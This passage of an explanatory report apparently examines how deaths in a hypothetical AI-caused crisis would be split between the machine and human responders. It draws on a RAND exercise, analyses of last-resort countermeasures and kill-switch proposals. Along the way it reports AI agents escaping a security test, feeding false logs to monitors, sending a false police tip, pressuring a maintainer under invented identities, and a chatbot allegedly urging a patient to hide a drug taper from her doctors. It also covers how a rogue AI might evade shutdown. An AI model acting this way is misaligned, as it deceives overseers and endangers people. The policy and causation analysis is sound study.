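# Who Caused the Deaths? Attributing Deaths in an AI-Caused Crisis to the Machine and to the People Who Respond

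## The question and the ways a crisis can kill

An AI-caused crisis is an emergency that an artificial intelligence system sets off by its own actions, for example by taking over the controls of a power station without being told to. A *machine death* is a death that the system's own action produces, with no human decision in between. A *response death* is a death that people bring about by something they do to stop, contain or escape the crisis, as when officials cut the power, a missile crew fires at the wrong aircraft, or an air force bombs a building with staff inside. A *responder* is anyone who acts to stop or limit the crisis, whether a soldier, a police officer, a grid operator or an employee of the company that built the system. The questions are how to count response deaths, what caused them, and who should answer for them morally and legally.

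Floods and earthquakes also kill partly through the response to them. But an AI system, unlike a flood, can feed false information to the responders. If a crew fires a missile because of a forged radar track, the resulting deaths seem attributable to both the machine and the responders.

### The state of the evidence

As of early December 2026, no AI system acting on its own is known to have set off mass deaths and a deadly response. Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025), in *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, knew of no widely publicised AI-caused disaster, and the incidents of 2026 have not changed that. In the best known of these, in July, AI agents (systems that carry out actions with software tools) broke out of a security test at OpenAI and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In November Stuart Russell,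 a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke of "significant loss of control events" but added that "so far" they were occurring in cyberspace, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which runs to 24 October, lists hacking attempts, invented identities and a false tip to a police website. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, and according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had disabled some safeguards and left internet access open, so the rate does not show how often products on sale would take such actions.

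The evidence on a deadly crisis is therefore indirect. It comes from exercises, such as those run by RAND, an American research institute, and from the death counts of earlier disasters, investigations of smaller incidents and experiments on blame. It also comes from theories of causation, moral argument and law. The public record may also lag behind events. The model sent the false tip on 18 July, and its developer, Anthropic, disclosed this on 9 October.

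American officials call the sort of event that could begin such a crisis an "SI control incident". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and two security agencies, defines this as an incident in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise either the limits their operator has set on the task or the means of human oversight. SI stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order requires official communications to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Examples, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, include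 unauthorised use of physical actuators, the parts through which software moves valves and motors. The definition excludes an agent hijacked by a hostile party, because such an agent counts as instructed. This exclusion matters for blame because a hijacked agent has a human wrongdoer behind it, while an uninstructed one may not.

It is uncertain whether AI agents could make a digital intrusion lethal. In August 2026, Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division named water plants and the power grid as places where a cyberattack could become a physical one, according to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The same article describes attackers who used AI agents to get into at least seven energy companies. People directed those agents, and stealing data from an energy company is very different from disabling its safety systems. The article also describes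 a separate wave of attacks on American water systems that showed no sign of AI. This evidence makes the opening of the case below conceivable but gives little indication of how likely it is.

### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. AI agents, acting without instruction from anyone, seize a city region's control systems. Thirty people die in crashes and plant failures. Officials cut power and networks for five days to stop the agents, and 120 people die because they cannot get medical care. The agents falsify an airliner's track to make it look like an attack, and an air defence crew shoots it down, killing 60. A military strike on a data centre running the agents kills 10 of its staff. In total, 220 people die. With no response at all, 500 would have died.

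How many of the 220 did the AI kill? Three rules of counting give three answers.

| Event | Deaths | Machine deaths only | Adding deaths from the machine's deception | Every death that needed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and plant failures | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Airliner shot down | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Power and network shutdown | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Strike on the data centre | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
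| Total | 220 | 30 (14%) | 90 (41%) | 220 (100%) |

All three figures are calculated correctly. The last looks the most damning but is the least informative, because the same test also gives a large figure for the humans. Of the 220 deaths, 190 (86%) would not have happened without something a responder did. The two percentages add up to far more than 100 because a single death can depend on both the attack and the response. One newspaper could report "AI kills 220" and another "Government response kills 190", and both numbers would be correct.

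The response killed 190 people but still lowered the death toll by 280. Without it, the machine would have killed 500 people. Instead, the machine killed 30, so the response prevented 470 machine deaths and caused 190 deaths of its own. These totals don't show whether the 190 would have died anyway. Suppose that the 30 would have died either way. If none of the 190 would have died without the response, then it saved 470 people and killed 190 who would have lived. If all of the 190 would have died anyway, it saved 280 people and killed nobody who would otherwise have lived. The net figure is the same in both cases, but the families of the 190 have a much stronger complaint in the first.

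A real inquiry could establish the 220 more reliably than the 500. It could count most of the dead, though it would struggle to distinguish deaths from lack of care from those that illness would have caused that week anyway. The 500 would come from a model of what the agents would have gone on to do, and the officials who ordered the shutdown would have good reason to prefer a high estimate.

Forecasts of AI deaths have the same ambiguity. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* reports that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in 2026 that the most likely cause of death for most of them was an "AI accident". The Turkish article also cites Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who estimates a 20% chance that badly aligned AI makes normal life impossible within a year and includes major wars among the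 possible side effects. Many deaths in such a war would be response deaths, so the first rule of counting would leave them out.

### Six routes to death

Pouresmaeil and colleagues classify each disaster as a whole, by its cause, as natural, human-caused, technological, AI-caused or a hybrid of these. Under their scheme, the invented case would be a human and AI hybrid, and all 220 deaths would get that one label. This report therefore needs a finer classification, based on how each death came about.

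The most direct way a crisis can kill is through the machine's own act, which accounts for the 30 deaths in crashes and plant failures. In a small real example, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the software failed to classify her correctly and did not start to brake, according to the Milwaukee Independent. The safety driver was distracted and might have prevented the death. But her inattention was not a decision that came between the software's error and the death, so this was a machine death under the definition above.

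People may also kill because a machine has told them something false, as with the 60 on the airliner. Harmless versions of this have already occurred. The false tip to the Philadelphia police concerned an unsolved murder and ended up as spam. In the British tests, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a software project, who refused, to accept malicious code. A machine can also cause deaths this way without deceiving anyone. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) describes a new AI tool at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. The tool, named SMART, sends recommendations for human controllers to consider. If a tool like this gave bad advice while working properly and a controller followed it, any resulting deaths would belong here too, but the 41% rule would leave them out because no person or machine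 had set out to deceive. Outsiders can also find it hard to establish what part software played in a human decision, as the dispute over the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has shown.

Deliberate defensive force differs because the responders may have the facts right. The officers who order the strike on the data centre know what the building is and can expect people to be inside. They kill 10 people to stop something worse. Protective measures are not aimed at anyone. The officials cut the power to deprive the agents of machines to run on, and 120 people die from the loss of clinics, telephones and ambulances. Peacetime measures can already be very broad. When communications failed at air traffic centres on 13 November 2026, the FAA grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled over 14,000 flights in two days.

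Delay or failure to act is harder to classify. Intruders were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity among its own agents only on the 19th. In the invented case, a faster shutdown might have saved some of the 30. Their deaths would still count as machine deaths because the machine's action killed them, but investigators would also want to know why nobody had acted. This route therefore overlaps with the first, and adding its deaths to the total would count them twice.

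The last route is retaliation against the wrong party, as when a government mistakes the attack for the work of a foreign state and strikes that state. The case contains no such deaths, but it is easy to imagine officials misattributing an attack under pressure. Three days after the November ground stop, Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, said on television "I believe that it's the SI", relaying the theory of an unnamed contact in the technology industry. The head of the FAA had already said that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*, reports that the agency had switched off its new routers and had still not determined the root cause. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, which had outages in the same days, traced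 theirs to a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. The episode shows that a senior official may name a culprit before engineers have found the cause. However, Mullin blamed AI for what looks like an equipment fault, whereas wrongful retaliation would require the opposite error of blaming someone else for an AI's attack.

### Four questions

Sorting deaths by route shows only how many people died in which way. What caused each death, who is to blame and who is legally liable are separate questions, though public discussion often treats them as one. The full headline of Reason's *AI is already killing people* (2026), an article on military surveillance and targeting software, continues "and governments are to blame". It combines a claim about cause with a claim about blame, and a reader could accept either and reject the other.

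One real death shows how much the answers can differ. A 31-year-old American software engineer with epilepsy died after reducing her medication. The recorded cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, so a count based on death certificates would attribute her death to epilepsy. Lebanon24's *وفاة امرأة بعد اتباع نصائح شات جي بي تي.. ماذا حصل؟* reports that her family's lawsuit alleges ChatGPT proposed a plan to taper off the drug and encouraged her not to tell her doctors. If that is right, the chatbot's advice may be a cause of her death even though no certificate mentions it. OpenAI replies that the case concerns an earlier version of the system and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, which addresses blame rather than cause. No court has yet ruled on liability.

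Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most American states the health care provider remains liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Many people in the field dislike this default. The American Medical Association argues that whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the harm should be accountable instead, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026).

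The airliner case raises all four questions. A human act based on false information from a machine killed sixty people. Both the forged track and the crew's shot were *but-for causes*, factors without which the deaths would not have happened. The crew might be to blame, but hardly if the forgery was perfect and they had seconds to decide. Blame might also fall on commanders who had provided no second way of checking a track, or on the developer of the agents. A legislature could make the state compensate the families even if nobody in the chain of command had done wrong.

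### What depends on the answers

Compensation depends on how the deaths are attributed. A fund for "victims of the AI attack" would cover 30, 90 or 220 families, depending on the rule its drafters chose, and the patients who died in the shutdown would be the largest group at risk of exclusion. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the new American guidance leaves victims of far milder incidents dangerously exposed. Punishment needs finer distinctions than a fund does, because a prosecutor has to deal with individuals: the officer who fired, the official who cut the power, the engineer who released the agents. If every death that would not have happened without the attack were attributed to the machine, all the responders would be cleared, including any who had been reckless.

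For regulators, the choice of rule can decide whether a law applies. If a statute imposed duties on a developer once its system had caused 100 deaths, the invented attack would meet that threshold on the broadest count but not on the other two. The routes also call for different remedies. Better testing of AI models might have prevented the attack, while generators and spare radios at clinics might have saved many of the 120 even with the attack under way. Existing records would give regulators limited help. According to an undated Milwaukee Independent article, which is not a strong source, no government agency, watchdog or industry group keeps a public database of deaths attributable to AI. The AI Incident Database does keep a public list, with entries numbered up to at least 1697, but it counts incidents rather than deaths. Entry 1697, for example, is about a police officer who used a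 licence-plate system to track a woman. The invented crisis could appear there as one incident whether the AI's share was 30 deaths or 220.

The most far-reaching effect of attribution is on the next responder. An official who orders the shutdown will face 120 families whose dead are named on death certificates. The people saved by the response don't know who they are, and no one can prove that any particular one of them would have died. An official who waits may preside over 500 deaths and be able to say that the machine caused them all. If courts and the public hold responders fully responsible for the deaths caused by the response, and give them no credit for deaths avoided, a cautious official has a reason to wait. Complete protection from blame also has a drawback, because a commander who will never have to answer for shooting down an airliner has less reason to check the radar track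 a second time.

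## How governments and the public would respond

An official who has to decide on a shutdown may not know who or what is attacking. In 2025 RAND put groups of American officials and analysts in that position, in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, and recorded what they would advise the president to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise.

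### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The runs took place over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each lasted about two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. RAND invited officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies, but 33 of the 50 players across the four runs were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. The other 17 were current or former government principals or staff. All 11 players in the fourth run had a government background, but only one of the 12 in the third did.

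RAND set the story in late 2025 or early 2026, a period that has since passed without an attack like the one it describes. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack of unknown origin has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the United States. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks abroad.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to act for themselves, for example by taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players recommend a new course of action and look back at their earlier advice.

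### A different response for each suspect

All four groups spent much of the first turn discussing who had launched the attack and whether China was involved, because they thought most other decisions depended on the answer. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would very quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

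Players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. A government would find it hard to hedge by doing a little of each, as unsure governments often do. The United States could not easily mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Chinese officials to work closely with it on a common threat. Even a limited mobilisation would put that cooperation at risk, and Beijing would see the same ships however sure Washington was of its case.

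The players didn't face the consequences of a wrong answer, since they only gave advice and learned the truth from the script in the second turn. But a wrong answer could kill people. Suppose the president blames China and prepares for war when AI agents are in fact responsible. At worst the two countries fight, and every death in the fighting is a response death from retaliation against the wrong party. Even if they don't fight, the United States loses a week of Chinese help while the agents take over more vehicles and plants. Anyone the agents kill with these counts as a machine death, yet some of the victims would have lived if the United States had identified the attacker correctly. A count based only on what killed each person would miss this effect of the mistake.

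The opposite mistake is also dangerous. If China had launched the attack and Washington blamed a rogue AI, American officials might share details of their network defences with the attacker and leave their forces unprepared. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because the agents in the scenario spread during the week between the two turns. Smith and colleagues report that players who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. That fear is likely to be strong early in a crisis, when evidence about the attacker is probably weak. Agents that could forge a radar track could presumably also forge some of the digital traces that investigators use to identify a hacker.

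Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Officials would have no reason to regret these measures once they learned who the attacker was, but they might regret them for other reasons. For example, a hospital that keeps its records in an isolated data centre loses access to them whether the attacker was China or an AI. Stronger defences carry much less risk of this kind than isolation does.

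### Shutdowns, counterattacks and civilians

Every group wanted to shut down machines that the attack might have infected but doubted that the US government could do it. Players did not know which systems were most at risk or whether anyone could coordinate a shutdown on that scale. They asked for a list of infrastructure to unplug and, having none, used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. That list is a reasonable guide to what a country needs to protect, but it includes health care, water and food, which would be dangerous to turn off.

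A government would need help with such a shutdown from the companies that make and run the machines, and many of the robots come from foreign manufacturers. Some players thought a shutdown switch would have to be a physical part of each machine, since compromised software might not carry out a command. Members of two groups also raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches were built into large numbers of everyday products.

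The players understood that a shutdown could hurt the people it was meant to protect. They asked for estimates of the secondary effects of emergency measures, for backup systems in finance, food and health care, and for shutdown plans that would avoid "catastrophic impacts on U.S. residents". The request for shutdown plans matters most for response deaths, like the 120 from the shutdown in the invented case. The players thought the United States had neither thought through a response plan nor built the capabilities for one.

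In the second turn, all four groups also wanted to attack the AI agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players wanted *rules of engagement*, the orders that tell armed forces when and against whom they may use force, for an opponent that exists mainly in cyberspace. Some of the missing rules would cover when people may be put at risk, such as whether a pilot may destroy a data centre while the night staff are inside, or whether a police officer may shoot at a self-driving bus that could be infected and has passengers on board. Without such rules, each pilot or police officer would have to decide alone, and investigators would have no agreed standard for judging the decision.

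Players in one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network. If so, an order to hold fire or restore the power might never arrive, and anyone who received one could not be sure it was genuine.

Two of the groups discussed the public, worrying mainly about panic in the first turn and about what people might do to defend themselves in the second. Some players thought the threat was large enough to call for a kind of civil defence, in which civilians might destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck systems needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. The players did not settle this, but both groups wanted the government to have a plan for communicating with the public.

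The objection seems stronger than the proposal, at least where people are inside a machine or depend on it. Smashing an empty delivery robot risks very little. But a civilian probably can't tell an infected machine from a healthy one, and if he disables a pump at a water plant or forces a self-driving car off the road, he may kill someone the AI never threatened. He would be a responder, like a soldier, but without training or a commander. If the government had asked citizens to do this, its request would also be a but-for cause of some of the deaths.

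### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, examines the most drastic measures in more detail in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considers three that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: an electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and the release of specialised AI to fight the rogue one. He assumes that the rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He also assumes that officials have already established this, which was the problem that took up the first turn of the exercise.

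An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics by inducing high voltages in anything that conducts. At the benchmark peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long picks up 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which can destroy the small components attached to it. Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, so the same antenna inside would pick up about 50 volts. Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. But long cables collect more energy than short ones, and he expects severe damage to the power grid. The pulse might therefore leave many of the AI's computers intact while cutting off the electricity that both the AI and the public need.

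The area that one explosion can cover is also limited. The warhead must generally explode less than 100 km up to produce peak strength on the ground. The pulse then reaches more than 1 million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the peak strength, and only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than 75% of it. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. His example of a worldwide attack assumes that a tenth of the Earth's 150 million or so square kilometres of land must be covered, which would take about 150 detonations. The attackers would have to pause between detonations, for an unknown length of time, while the atmosphere recovered. An attack on a short list of known data centres would need far fewer detonations.

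Vermeer argues that such an attack would make sense only if four things were true. The pulse would have to damage the right electronics, which nobody can know without trying it. The United States would need enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them. Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from massive retaliation, although a nuclear explosion over their territory would look like the start of a war unless they had received a credible explanation beforehand. Finally, the attack would have to harm the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it harmed humanity's efforts to survive.

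To meet this last condition, the pulse must weaken the AI more than it weakens people's ability to fight it. Suppose, for illustration, that the pulse disabled 60% of the computers on which the AI ran, but also 90% of the power, telephones and computers that people needed to fight what was left. The AI would be weaker, but humanity would be in a worse position than before. If the AI could restore itself from backups or act through shielded robots, it might recover before people did.

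An attack that meets the condition could still kill more people than it saves, because the condition covers only each side's capacity to continue the fight. A pulse could cripple the AI, leave people able to finish it off, and still kill a very large number through the loss of water, heating and medical care. Officials would need to estimate separately whether more people would die with the attack than without it. Almost any attack that worked would save lives overall if the AI was about to kill everyone, but if the AI threatened thousands, even a pulse that worked perfectly could easily kill more people than it saved. Vermeer accordingly considers the pulse only as a response to an existential threat, and thinks it may not be a viable option even then.

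A government considering an internet shutdown would also have to weigh the harm to people against the effect on the AI. Vermeer thinks the most workable method is an attack on the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers were shut down, most lookups would probably fail within a day. But people need the names far more than software does. A patient trying to reach a pharmacy online would be unable to, while a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly.

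Physically disconnecting the network would be harder for an AI to evade but is probably infeasible, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organise finding and removing it without the internet. Vermeer expects a shutdown to cause serious harm to human well-being, depending on which services stop and for how long, but does not estimate deaths.

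Specialised AI would do less damage to the things people rely on. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would track it down and delete it. Both are speculative. A hunter may need as much independence as the system it hunts, and if its makers restrain it enough to keep control, it may be too weak to win. Vermeer treats a kill switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

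Tool AI of this sort would complicate the count of deaths. If a hunter deleted the software that ran a hospital's ventilators, the resulting deaths would belong with the response deaths, because people would have released the hunter to stop the crisis. They could be mistaken for machine deaths, since no human decision would come between the hunter's action and the deaths. Adding them to the rogue AI's total would attribute to it deaths that the hunter caused.

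Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. If officials know which machines to stop, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would be better. He also recommends that governments coordinate with partners before a crisis, so they can respond locally and together. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". For impossible cases, he calls for early investment in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. Most of the difficult decisions about response deaths arise in the extremely costly cases, where a drastic measure might still work.

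### Emergency powers and plans in 2026

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power to a known building both quickly and lawfully, though this seems a modest step next to 150 nuclear explosions. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm runs an AI agent on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing. The model's developer cannot switch the agent off because it controls neither the agent nor the hardware.

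Colgan and colleagues list six possible responses in order. Officials and companies would start with monitoring, then withdraw the agent's passwords and network access, shut down the model, and shut down the facility. If these steps failed, they could force network companies to cut the facility's connections, and then disconnect it from the power grid. Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive step. It may also fail, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power. If a utility could disconnect the building only by cutting off the whole district, homes and clinics without generators would lose power while the AI continued to run.

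Colgan and colleagues' analysis excludes agents that can move to other computers faster than officials can act. They accept that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. They also warn that a capable AI could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown.

A less drastic approach is to choose the narrowest measure that would work. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that disconnecting a data centre is very different from disconnecting one chip, and that broader measures may do more collateral damage. Officials would have to find out where the incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who had the technical means to carry it out. This advice is sensible, but the RAND players lacked the information it requires. An official who can't locate the agents must either take a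 broad measure or do nothing.

American legislators have also proposed emergency powers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but in the RAND scenario the agents spread around the world within about a week, so the report could arrive long after an order would have been useful. The bill would cover only systems that cost over $100 million to train and whose operators had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example might well fall below the $500 million threshold.

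California's proposals would allow faster action. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, the state government recommended in November that officials be able to halt a model at once if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before court review, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order, and that investigation would be a natural place to count any deaths the shutdown had caused. The legislature would have to approve these recommendations.

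The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September (Hale, 2026, *UK government rejects calls for an AI 'kill switch'*). In Washington, the president's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Its remit reportedly includes how Washington should respond to AI incidents (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

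Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Their complaint could go further, since a law may specify who can switch off a data centre but not who checks first whether a hospital depends on it.

### Would a disaster bring strong action?

People concerned about AI risk use the term *warning shot* for a harmful event that is limited in scale but raises alarm about worse to come. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, applies the term to the AI agent incidents of 2026. Some hope a warning shot would prompt strong action in time to prevent a larger disaster. Sceptics expect confusion, with officials misidentifying the cause, or blaming whoever misused the technology and leaving the technology itself alone.

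The speed of the political response to incidents in 2026 gives some support to the hopeful view. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the incident as a "wake-up call". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch, which had been part of a bill he vetoed in 2024. He also signed a law creating a system to certify independent organisations to review AI models. If incidents that killed nobody could have this effect on a governor who had rejected similar ideas, a disaster that killed many people would presumably have a larger one.

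Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are privately planning for public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planners assume that Democrats, who gained power in the midterm elections, would try to shut AI down quickly. Many unnamed people in the industry told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

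However, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, four months after its introduction. The company planners also see obstacles to a shutdown: much of the economy now depends on investment in AI, Congress may not understand the technology, and anyone can already download many capable models. One Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can put party differences aside in a real crisis, as it did during Covid and the financial crisis of 2008. Those examples show that Congress can act quickly under pressure, but they are weaker evidence that it would agree to restrict an industry, because much of the emergency action in both crises was spending.

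The sceptics can point to the first turn of the RAND exercise, in which 26 people were dead and the players could not tell who was responsible. The public would have less information than a group with intelligence briefings, and would hear several explanations before investigators finished their work. The homeland security secretary blamed AI for the outage of November 2026, while the head of the aviation agency saw no evidence that AI was involved. Their disagreement supports the prediction of confusion, but it counts somewhat against the idea that officials would overlook an AI, since one of them was too quick to suspect it.

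The evidence for the prediction that misusers would get the blame is mixed. In November the US Justice Department announced a task force on AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force's founding memorandum mentions protecting American leadership from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. A body with that purpose would naturally look for a human wrongdoer. But prosecuting people is the department's job, so its priorities are a poor guide to how the government as a whole would assign blame.

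Sometimes a person who misused AI is at fault. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. After a larger attack, a criminal and an uncontrolled machine could both remain plausible culprits for weeks. The preamble to California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites both apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI and agents that worked to defeat security measures. AI companies also have an interest in which explanation people accept. Their executives told Curi that they want to shape the policies leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe, and a company whose model had killed people would probably prefer the explanation that a criminal had misused it.

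The kill switch bill is a better example for the sceptics. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Legislators knew that an AI agent was responsible and reacted within days, but they still wrote a bill that might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Congress could correct the definitions before passing the bill, but the case shows that correct attribution does not guarantee a fitting response.

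The two sides are partly addressing different questions. So far politicians have reacted quickly, as the hopeful side would expect, but their measures have been uneven and mostly unfinished, as the sceptics would expect. Their record doesn't show what they would do after hundreds of deaths. Strong action combined with confusion about the cause would lead to the most response deaths, and neither side's arguments rule that out. If the public demanded immediate action, a government might order a shutdown or a military strike before anyone knew whether it would stop the attack.

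### What the exercise leaves unmeasured

The RAND players were advising a fictional president, and nobody could die or go to prison because of their mistakes. Real officials might be more cautious, or more aggressive if people they knew had died. RAND's series is named Day After AGI (AGI stands for *artificial general intelligence*, roughly an AI that can match people at any intellectual task), which gave players who knew the name a reason to suspect an AI from the start. Officials in a real crisis would not have that hint and might blame China sooner.

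The method also has smaller problems. RAND changed the scenario and the options slightly between the four runs, so the runs are not exact repetitions. It chose many of the players for their interest or experience in AI, and they may have taken the threat more seriously than a typical cabinet would. RAND analysts then picked out the main issues from written notes. A concern that came up in all four runs is probably robust among people like these players, but the notes cannot show how a president would weigh it against other concerns, or how often a real government would blame the wrong attacker.

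The 26 deaths in Los Angeles were part of the script, and Smith and colleagues do not estimate how many people the recommended measures would have killed. A player could propose shutting down a region's infrastructure without learning what happened to patients there. RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. To estimate deaths caused by the response, the designers would also have to assign casualties to each option, for instance by working out how many people in a district use ventilators at home and how long the batteries last. Those figures would have to come from real blackouts.

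## Dividing a death between two causes: the formal accounts

Even with an exact list of the people who died in a blackout, investigators would have to decide whether the shutdown caused each death. Knowing that power cuts kill patients in general would not be enough to decide a particular case. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have devised exact tests for the causes of particular events, and some have tried to use the results to assign each cause a share.

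### The but-for test

The simplest way to look for a cause is the but-for test, under which a factor caused a death if the death would not have happened without it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the Cornell computer scientist Halpern (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in lawsuits over injuries and traces it back at least to David Hume in 1748. The test works well for the airliner in the invented case, where both the forged track and the launch order count as causes.

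Suppose a patient at home depends on a ventilator that has no battery. At nine in the morning, the agents' command opens the circuit breaker for her street. At the same moment, the shutdown that officials ordered an hour earlier takes down the grid that feeds her street. Either event alone would have stopped the ventilator and killed her, so removing just one of them would not have prevented her death. By the but-for test, then, neither caused it, which can't be right.

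This result holds only if we apply the test to the one command. If we apply it to the attack as a whole, the attack passes, because without it officials would have had no reason to cut the power and the patient would have lived. The shutdown still fails, so an official under investigation would have good reason to prefer applying the test to the whole attack.

A neighbour on the same kind of ventilator dies within minutes when officials cut his power at nine. The agents had set their command to cut power to his street at ten. The shutdown plainly killed him, yet it fails the but-for test because he would have died an hour later anyway. Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one potential cause produces the effect before another can. Investigators could instead ask whether he would have died at nine without the shutdown, and the shutdown would then pass the test. But under that version,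 anything that changes the time of a death by even a minute counts as a cause of it, including the doctor who kept him alive until that morning.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

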